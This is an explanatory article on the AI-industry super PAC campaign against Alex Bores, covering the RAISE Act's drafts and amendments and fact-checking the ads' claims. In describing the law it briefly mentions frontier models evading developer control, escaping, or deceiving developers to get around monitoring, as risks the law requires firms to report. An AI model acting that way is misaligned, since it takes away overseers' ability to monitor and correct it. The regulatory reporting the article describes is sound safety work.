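# Super PAC advertising against Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's RAISE Act

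## What was the RAISE Act, and who set out to defeat its sponsor?

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable and costly artificial intelligence models. In 2026 he ran for the US House of Representatives in central Manhattan. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded mainly by AI investors and executives, made him its first target. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, as Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the bill.

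Part of the fight was over what Bores's law did, which changed over time. Three texts were called the RAISE Act: the bill its sponsors introduced in March 2025, the bill the legislature passed that June, and the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December on condition of a rewrite, which followed in March 2026.

### The bill that passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the Senate as S6953, and Bores sponsored the Assembly version, A6453. Both houses had passed it by 12 June 2025, according to the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*.

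As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered very few companies. It applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. A model counted as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations and over $100 million worth of computing. Smaller models could also count if a developer had spent more than $5 million making them by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. Universities were exempt for academic research. A start-up that built its product on another company's model had no duties under the bill.

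Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against the worst harms, its cybersecurity, and its procedure for testing whether the model was dangerous, including whether it could evade the developer's control. It also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and similar material redacted, and send a copy to the state's attorney general and its homeland security division. It also had to record test results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and keep those records for five years after the model went out of use.

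The bill's central term was "critical harm", which meant that at least 100 people died or were badly hurt, or that the damage came to $1 billion or more. The usual shorthand, "a hundred deaths", overstates the threshold because serious injuries also counted. The harm also had to happen in one of two ways. Either the model helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a person caused the harm with a model's help, the developer was responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it. The definition did not cover biased hiring tools or deepfakes used for fraud.

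Two provisions placed real constraints on developers. The first gave a developer 72 hours to tell the state about a "safety incident". The term covered warning signs as well as disasters, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), a critical failure of its controls, and a model acting without a user's request, but only if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The second barred a large developer from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

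Under that ban, developers judged for themselves whether they could release a model, and no official had to approve it first. The attorney general could then sue for an injunction or for a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one. Private citizens could not sue under the act.

An earlier version of the bill was tougher. The March 2025 print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It also barred developers from punishing employees who reported dangers, and it let courts disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability. Its fines were 5 percent of the developer's total computing cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. Legislators removed all of these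 provisions before passage, and the passed bill instead capped fines at $10 million and $30 million. Those caps equal the earlier percentages for a company with $200 million in computing costs, so they favoured companies that had spent more.

The legislature had removed audits and whistleblower protections from the bill by June. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists both among the provisions missing from the final law, so a reader could mistake these cuts for concessions to the governor.

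### What Hochul changed

The bill did not reach Hochul's desk until December. Berman and Oberfield quote her approval message, in which she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she first proposed replacing the entire text with the exact wording of a weaker California law, and legislators then negotiated the return of some measures that went further than California's. She signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

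Hochul signed the June text that day, on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed corrections, or "chapter amendments", in its next session. New York governors can sign bills on this basis. The law firm Cooley reports in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 and that it closely tracks the California act, with a few important differences.

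The amending bill, S8828, repealed the June article and replaced it with a new one.

| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Law as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Worst harms | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
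| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 where someone is in imminent danger |
| Who receives them | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent warnings go to an appropriate authority such as the police |
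| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The loss of the deployment ban and the tenfold cut in fines are the plainest concessions. For the smallest company in the top tier, a $3 million fine is at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. The amended law also narrows the definition of an incident, a less visible concession. Under the June text, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it showed an increased risk of disaster. Now theft of the weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only once it has led to death or bodily injury. The law still requires one kind of report before anyone is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

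In other respects the law became broader. The casualty threshold is lower, and the law now includes a model evading its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. Large developers must send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use only internally. They must also file a statement of who owns them and pay for the office that supervises them, which can write further rules. Developers below the $500 million threshold must also report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the act's $1 million and $3 million fines apply only to large developers.

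So Route Fifty's description of the law as "watered down" is fair when compared with the June bill. The sponsors compared the law with what other states had. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office called it "nation-leading" and credited the two sponsors with overcoming millions of dollars of lobbying by large technology firms.

### Leading the Future

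The RAISE Act addresses the risk of mass casualties from AI, and people who work on AI disagree sharply about how likely those are. In that dispute, "doomer" is a disparaging word for someone who supposedly believes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Few of the people labeled doomers call themselves that, and the word blurs the difference between expecting a disaster and wanting precautions against one.

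Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Many give to global health or animal welfare, while some members and major donors prioritize catastrophic risk from AI and fund research and advocacy on it. The movement's reputation suffered badly from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a large donor to politicians and effective-altruist causes. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

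Leading the Future, which took the other side of this dispute, launched in late August 2025, some ten weeks after the legislature passed the RAISE Act and before Hochul had acted on it. Its central organisation is a super PAC. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains that a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, but cannot give money to a candidate or coordinate with a campaign. Its advertising is therefore an "independent expenditure", which it must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A candidate's own committee can take only a few thousand dollars from each donor per election, so a handful of rich people can put far more into a House race through a super PAC than they could give to a candidate.

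The network presented itself as the industry's political voice. It claimed more than $100 million in commitments in its launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Its supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale; and Perplexity, an AI search company. The network pledged to support candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not, in both primaries and general elections. New York was one of the four states where it planned to begin.

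Two political strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run it. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm whose clients include more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto worked in New York Democratic politics as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo.

Leading the Future's money came from fewer people than its list of supporters suggests. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the FEC filing for 2025, shows $50.1 million in contributions. The only contributors that year were Andreessen Horowitz's management company, which gave $25 million, Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave $12.5 million each, and Perplexity, which gave $100,000. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, lists the venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million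 each by the end of March 2026. Together they had given two-thirds of the super PAC's contributions by then.

The network itself reports larger totals. It told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by April the figure was over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). These totals include affiliated groups, some of them nonprofits that do not have to name their donors, so outsiders cannot fully check the totals against public filings.

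Leading the Future's main super PAC bought no campaign ads in 2025. It gave money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Each received $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that each received another $10 million in the second quarter, after which the main super PAC still held $31.5 million. A third offshoot, Build American AI, is a nonprofit for issue ads. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its purpose as promoting federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation.

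Because of this arrangement, a Manhattan Democrat who saw an attack ad on Bores saw the name Think Big at the end of it, and no mention of Andreessen or OpenAI's president. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, argues that the layers obscure where the money came from. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were routing payments through shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Think Big's own funders are on the public record. Transformer's *Think Big* puts the super PAC's receipts to mid-October 2026 at $25.03 million, of which Leading the Future gave $24.5 million and Ron Conway the rest.

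According to the same page, Think Big reported spending on 17 candidates, supporting 16 and opposing only Bores. It spent $8.16 million of its $18.79 million against him, and no more than $1.43 million to support any other candidate.

Leading the Future resembles Fairshake, the super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies and their investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, built for the 2024 elections. Citation Needed says that Leading the Future was explicitly modelled on Fairshake and that the two share a strategist. Like Leading the Future, Fairshake had one arm for each party. In its best-known primary campaign, it spent about $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running for the Senate in California. The ads didn't mention cryptocurrency. Porter came third, though it is unclear how much the ads contributed. The method suits an industry with an unpopular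 or obscure cause because voters don't need to care about that cause, and other legislators can still work out why the money was spent.

Leading the Future presented itself as a supporter of federal AI regulation. Vlasto told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the network's candidates would work for "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI". The industry calls differing state laws a "patchwork" and favors pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. There is a reasonable case for this, since a developer offers one model to the whole country and would have to satisfy every state's rules at once. But Congress had not passed a national framework, and striking down state laws first would have left nothing in their place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz were helping lead a $100 million push against tougher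 AI laws, and placed the network's position close to that of David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

The RAISE Act left more room for a federal standard than this dispute might suggest. The March 2025 draft explicitly would not apply where federal law pre-empted it. The amended law lets the new state office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, if the developer sends New York copies of its reports.

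### The race for Nadler's seat

Before entering politics, Bores worked as a technologist, including several years at the data-analysis company Palantir. He won a State Assembly seat in 2022 and represents the 73rd district, on the East Side of Manhattan. The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) reports this, though its wording is garbled. In 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, the long-serving Democrat retiring from New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12). *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) covers the race.

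The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who wins the seat. New York holds no run-off in congressional primaries, so the candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half the vote. Lasher had worked in New York government and politics for years, and he had Nadler's endorsement. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who had become a prominent critic of Trump, were running for office for the first time. Both were far better known than the two legislators.

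By 19 February 2026, four months before the vote, Think Big had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The article also reported that Public First, a rival network with money from the AI company Anthropic, had entered the race on Bores's side. By June there was heavy advertising in the race. Three of the five commercials in a break during a televised debate were about Bores, Fortune (2026) reported.

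The early start also meant that the first attacks ran before the amended RAISE Act became law. Hochul and the legislature had announced the outline of their agreement in December, but she did not sign the new text until 27 March. A claim made about the act that winter could refer to the June bill, with its deployment ban and $30 million fines, or to the milder law that those involved knew was coming.

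## What did Leading the Future say about the bill, and was it accurate?

Between November 2025 and February 2026, Leading the Future repeatedly attacked the RAISE Act in nearly the same words, while Hochul and the legislature were rewriting it. Some of the claims fit the June 2025 bill better than the final law, though the complaint about bureaucrats fits the final law better.

### From the first statement to the February revision

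Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, the strategists who run the network, named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that they accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" and warned that it would "handcuff" New York and the whole country in competing for AI jobs and innovation. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, a repost of CNBC's report from that day, quotes more of their statement. They called the act a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would hold the United States back and "open the door for China" to win the contest for AI leadership. They said bills like it would also limit economic growth, "leave users exposed to foreign influence and manipulation" and undermine national security. They wanted "one clear and consistent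 national regulatory framework" instead.

Their target in November was the June bill, since the negotiated version did not yet exist.

Bores expected the ads to avoid AI because he thought the public was on his side. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he said in an interview for Politico Magazine's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). But the first ad, released in the second week of December by Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, attacked him on AI. The 42-second ad showed his grim face superimposed on the State Capitol in Albany, with ominous music playing.

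Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* reproduces most of the script from the Washington Post. The ad said that Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and that his bill "hands AI to state regulators". It said the bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", "crush innovation", "cost New York jobs" and "fail to keep people safe". After a passage tying Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the script called for "one smart national policy" that would set clear standards for safe AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025) quotes the slogan from the same newspaper: "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress."

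Think Big spent nearly $120,000 airing the ad that month, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), or about 1.5 percent of the $8.16 million it eventually spent against Bores. The network spent more than $700,000 on an ad it released at the same time for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. Gober's ad was only about investing in American technology and beating China, and did not mention AI, as Gold noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, a CNN report.

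The primary was still six months away, but Hochul's decision on the bill was imminent. Politico Magazine reported rumors that she might weaken it. President Trump announced in the same week that he would sign an order against state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. The ad therefore ran while New York politicians were still negotiating the text, though nobody has shown that it influenced them. Vlasto said the ad had a different purpose, which was to present Bores as an "outlier" from a bipartisan consensus about AI.

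In January Vlasto repeated the central charge, telling City & State that Bores's legislation would "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats". In February he changed it. *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an NBC story, quotes him attacking "The original RAISE Act as Assemblyman Bores proposed it, which was ultimately rejected". The rest of his sentence repeated the November statement almost word for word, including the references to a patchwork and China. The new wording let the network keep attacking Bores's bill without attacking the version Hochul had negotiated.

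By the summer, Leading the Future was citing its support for the negotiated version of the bill as evidence of its own moderation. When CNBC asked whether the network opposed state laws, Vlasto denied it and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). CNBC explained that the network supported the final law but opposed a lawmaker who had wanted a stronger one. That position is coherent, but voters would not have guessed it from the December ad alone.

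### A "chaotic patchwork"

The patchwork claim is the easiest to test, because California had already enacted a comparable law when the ad ran. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Readers of CNBC's November report could easily have missed this, because it mentioned only a California AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed "in September". The vetoed bill was SB 1047, which he rejected in September 2024.

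Gluck (2025) compared the June bill with the California law point by point in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The last column of the table below adds New York's amended law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York bill when the ad ran | New York law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; some distilled models | As in California |
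| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | As in California |
| Public safety plan | Detailed framework | Less detailed protocol | As in California |
| Report with each new model | Required | Not required | As in California |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger |
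| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fines | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ownership filing and supervision fee | No | No | Yes |

Leading the Future had some grounds for opposing the June bill. If New York's courts had found a release unreasonably risky, the company would have had to withhold the model from New York or change it for everyone. No other state had such a rule. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, which takes no side in the campaign, found that the earlier text would have diverged "much more sharply" from California's law and could have created meaningfully different rules on the two coasts.

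The rules in the table differ, but they don't conflict, because obeying one state's rule never means breaking the other's. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline. One that holds back a dangerous model to satisfy New York breaks no California rule, and the two safety documents could share most of their contents. The June bill would have meant extra legal work and, for a risky model, following the stricter state's rule. That is a burden, but "chaotic" exaggerates it. One bill also cannot create a patchwork alone, and New York was only the second state to enact a law of this kind.

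After the amendments, little of the complaint still applied. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes the two states' required frameworks, transparency reports and definitions of catastrophic risk as the same. Cooley, another law firm, considers a single compliance program feasible if companies allow for New York's shorter deadlines, ownership filings and higher fines for repeat violations. Some of the remaining differences came from bargaining. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and legislators got $3 million for repeat violations.

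The amended law could still diverge further from California's, because New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, a power California's law doesn't give its agencies. So far, though, state rules have become more uniform. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites New York's change of course as an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states adopt California's rules. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* compares an Illinois measure with the New York and California laws and finds that all three share a core duty to publish a framework. The patchwork charge was therefore partly right about the June bill, though overstated, and mostly wrong about the law that replaced it.

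### Innovation and New York jobs

Two Democratic governors had similar worries. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 amid concern that it would chill the industry. Gluck points out that SB 1047 originally contained the same kind of release ban as New York's bill. Hochul complained that the duties in the June bill were not specific enough. The main difficulty was the word "unreasonable," because a company's lawyers could not know in advance how much risk a court would tolerate. As a result, a cautious company might delay a useful model or weaken it.

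This argument concerns a few very large companies, however, while the ad was about innovation in general. The bill did not apply to the start-ups, banks and hospitals that build on those companies' models. Leading developers also already did much of what the bill required. In the findings of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. The legislators had an interest in making their law look modest, but if they were right, the paperwork added little cost.

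Another problem with the jobs claim is that a company could not have escaped the bill just by moving jobs out of New York. The New York State Senate text applied to any frontier model that a company developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. An AI company with its engineers in Texas would have had the same duties as one with its engineers in Manhattan if both sold to New Yorkers. To avoid the law, a company would have had to keep its models out of New York altogether and give up one of the richest markets in the country. The script, as the Washington Post quoted it, did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or explain how the losses would happen.

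There is no direct evidence yet for or against the network's claims that the bill would "crush innovation" and "cost New York jobs". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and regulators never enforced the June version, so no one can measure how either affected hiring or research. The network stated both forecasts as facts, and the jobs claim lacked a plausible mechanism. It could fairly have warned that a vague ban might slow some releases.

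Moffatt and Vlasto's word "uninformed" is easier to check. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, and TechCrunch reported that he consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill. He dropped the requirement for outside audits after those talks because, he said, the industry refused to accept it. He had plainly heard the industry's views, though the network could reasonably say that he reached the wrong conclusions.

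### China

The argument about China is that the American lead will shrink if American companies must spend weeks on tests and legal review before each release and Chinese companies do not. Trump's December order used the same reasoning, saying that state regulation hampers the country's ability to win a race with its adversaries, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026).

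The June bill was a poor example of the problem. It set no waiting period and did not require any official's approval. Its definition of deployment excluded training, development and evaluation, so a company could build and study a model as powerful as it liked. Foreign developers, including Chinese ones, would have had the same duties as American ones if they met the spending threshold and offered their models in New York, though the state would have found those duties harder to enforce against them.

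The release ban was the only provision that could have held back an American model, and it applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. To argue that the ban helped China, the network had to believe either that the country should release such models anyway or that New York's attorney general and courts would mistake safe models for dangerous ones. The second position is reasonable because judges have little experience with these questions, though it concerns only errors in borderline cases. Moffatt and Vlasto said the act would let China win, but they did not make this argument.

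Parts of the bill could instead have hindered a rival state, since stealing a model's weights is one of the quickest ways to catch up. The bill required developers to describe their protections against unauthorized access, including by "sophisticated actors", and to report thefts that raised the risk of disaster. The claim that the bill would "leave users exposed to foreign influence and manipulation" has no basis in its text. The bill did not deal with propaganda, and it left every other law on the subject in force. The broader claim about China was speculation, and the network offered nothing to support it.

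### "Albany bureaucrats"

Bores did want Albany to regulate AI in the loose sense that his bill gave state officials a role, but the ad's phrase "hands AI to state regulators" went further. The June bill created no new agency, license or power to write rules. It relied on existing offices, and the elected attorney general could stop a release only by persuading a judge. Gluck concluded that California's law gave its technology department broader regulatory authority than the New York bill gave anyone.

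The best defense of the ad is that a lawsuit over an "unreasonable" risk would have replaced the company's judgment with a state official's, at least until the court ruled. An injunction could have taken a model off the market. That is considerable power, but it is the kind prosecutors ordinarily have, not day-to-day control by a bureaucracy.

Hochul's amendments brought the law much closer to what the ad described. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and demand further reports. The largest developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing their ownership statement, and they face a fine of $1,000 for each day it is late. The bill that Think Big attacked in December gave no unelected official comparable authority. Leading the Future still supports the final law, which suggests that it objected more to the release ban and the large fines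 than to giving bureaucrats power.

### "Fail to keep people safe"

The ad could have made a better argument on this point. Supporters of stronger regulation could say that the June bill left developers to judge their own risks, that legislators had removed the independent audits, and that the bill ignored most of the harms people already encounter, such as fraud and bad advice from chatbots. Gluck observed that neither New York's bill nor California's required specific tests, which left it unclear how much testing would satisfy either. Bores's own team called the act a "first step", according to The New Republic.

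The ad's claim that the bill was too weak to protect anyone is hard to reconcile with its claim that the bill would have crushed innovation. A law can be both burdensome and useless, but the ad gave no reason to believe this one was. The network also later supported a version that lacks the release ban and requires reports of stolen model weights only after someone has been hurt.

In the script, Leading the Future also asked who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". The RAISE Act was about mass-casualty and billion-dollar disasters, not children, but a parent watching the ad could reasonably have thought the argument was over chatbots and teenagers. The ad's accuracy was therefore mixed. The bill could not guarantee safety and did not try to address everyday harms, but the ad gave viewers no reason to think it would fail at what it did attempt.

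The quoted script leaves out the few facts viewers would have needed to judge the ad for themselves. It does not mention that the bill covered a handful of the largest developers, or that its main requirement was to publish a safety plan and report dangerous incidents. It also omits that California had a similar law, that Micah Lasher, a rival in the same primary, had co-sponsored the bill, and that the bill was popular. The New Republic cites a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of New York respondents supported it. In a Gallup survey that Gold quotes, 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. Such broad support may explain why the ad objected to Albany regulating AI rather than to regulation itself.

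### Was the original act "rejected"?

Vlasto could have meant either the tougher draft of March 2025 or the bill that passed in June when he referred to "the original RAISE Act as Assemblyman Bores proposed it". Legislators cut the March draft's audits and employee protections before passage, so it is fair to say they rejected parts of that draft.

If Vlasto meant the June bill, the claim is false. Both houses passed it, and Hochul agreed to sign it in its original form, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, a repost of a TechCrunch story. When Vlasto made his statement in February, the June text was the only version of the RAISE Act that Hochul had signed into law. It also seems to have been in force for a few days, because its last section said it would take effect 90 days after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026, and Hochul did not sign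 the replacement until 27 March.

Still, the claim is partly true, because the replacement that Hochul demanded dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. The network could argue that this was a rejection of Bores's approach to enforcement. But the core of the act survived, since large developers must still publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The network could accurately have said that the bill was "watered down", but by saying "rejected" it told voters that Bores had lost, when he got much of what he wanted.

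### "One smart national policy"

The ad presented national policy as the alternative to Bores, but he was running for Congress, which would have to write that policy, and in February he published a plan for it. NBC News Clone reported that he proposed a national version of the RAISE Act with mandatory independent safety testing, which is stronger than anything in the New York law. Such a law could be hard to pass. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) noted that Congress had tried and failed for more than a decade to pass a national data privacy law.

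The network called for a national standard, but Bores told NBC, "They don't want a national standard." He called its strategists "clearly liars" and said they opposed any standard and spoke of a federal one only to justify overriding the states. The network's spokesperson denied this, telling The New Republic in June that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong", and Vlasto told CNBC that he wanted a broad and consistent national framework and that Congress should act urgently.

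Bores overstated his case. Leading the Future says it supports the final RAISE Act, which imposes binding duties on AI developers, and CNBC found that it and its rival Public First both favored some guardrails, including protections for children online. An organization opposed to every standard would not have endorsed that law. The endorsement may have been tactical, since the law had already passed and the network needed to answer the charge that it opposed all standards. But Bores offered no evidence of what the network privately believes, which he would need to call it a liar.

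His point about how little the network had specified was better supported. In November Moffatt and Vlasto described a framework that would strengthen the economy, create jobs, support communities and protect users. These are goals, not rules about what a developer must test or publish, or when it must hold a model back. Vlasto's comments to CNBC in July were no more specific, and he cited a New York statute rather than a federal bill to show that the network accepted regulation.

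The main federal proposals of the period did not settle the matter in the network's favor either. In May 2025, before Leading the Future existed, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. Gounardes and Bores (2025) called the result a "regulatory vacuum" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*. That November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add language against state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants a federal safety standard, but its technology director criticized the attempt, writing in *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* that the Republican proposals had "missed the mark" (Whittaker, 2025). CNBC reported that by July 2026 Republicans had tried several times to override state laws and had failed each time.

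So the two sides disagreed less about whether to have a federal rule than about what should happen to state laws before one exists, and whether states could go further afterward. A federal law can set a ceiling, which forbids states to add anything, or a floor, which lets them be stricter. The industry wants something close to a ceiling. Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be the foundation of anything House Republicans did. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, accepted that a comprehensive federal law could properly displace state ones, but his group fought efforts to remove state laws before one passed. House Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set a federal floor for privacy, so a compromise was at least conceivable.

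Few people were working on national standards. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said there seemed to be "little energy being spent on actually writing those standards" before the midterm elections, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), which carried the NPR report. As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. California's act had been in force for almost a year and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January, so the state laws that the ad had called a threat to safe AI were the closest the country had to a national policy.

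## What motives did the messaging give Bores, and does the evidence support them?

Leading the Future also gave a reason why Bores wrote the RAISE Act. In November 2025 its two strategists called the act "ideological", though the parts of their statement that reporters quoted did not name the ideology. Josh Vlasto named it in January 2026, telling City & State that Bores was pushing the bill "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters" when the country needed serious national solutions. In March, in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, Vlasto called Bores himself "part of this 'doomer' ecosystem".

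The January statement described Bores as a politician giving his supporters what they wanted, while the March statement described him as a doomer himself. Someone who already shares his supporters' beliefs has no need to appease them. To prove the first charge, Vlasto would have needed evidence that Bores shaped the bill to please these supporters, and to prove the second, evidence of what Bores expects AI to do. For both, the network mostly pointed to who had given Bores money.

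By May, the emphasis had shifted from Bores's beliefs to the claim that he had been bought. Vlasto said Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors and "the Effective Altruist community" (Nguyen, 2026, *AI tried to bury this politician*).

### Where the vocabulary came from

About a week before Leading the Future named Bores as its first target, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced Sacks's claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and had mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She argued that much of their money came from a few donors in the effective altruism movement, who had together spent more than $1 billion on catastrophic risk from AI. Her list included Dustin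 Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's organization Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest funder.

Sacks also claimed that this money had manufactured the public's distrust. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is almost no evidence of the donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reason to doubt the claim. He said that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about.

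Vlasto may have picked up his phrase from this argument, since Weiss-Blatt maps an "AI existential risk ecosystem", but nobody has documented a link. The network's quarrel with this camp began before Bores entered the congressional race in October 2025. When Leading the Future launched that August, the Washington Post described its goal as "to quash a philosophical debate" over whether AI might overpower humanity, in a passage that Slashdot reproduces.

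### What voters saw

The ads gave voters a simpler story about Bankman-Fried. The December ad's narrator said Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". The ad showed a New York Times story from that month about a fundraiser attended by "proponents of effective altruism", and then a picture of Bankman-Fried in prison. Vlasto told Politico Magazine, "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," and the picture does show him in one.

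Few viewers would have known what effective altruism was, but many would have remembered the fraud at FTX. By cutting from the news story to the imprisoned Sam Bankman-Fried, the ad implied that the guests at the fundraiser were his associates. The story established only that some of them belonged to the effective altruism movement, as he once had.

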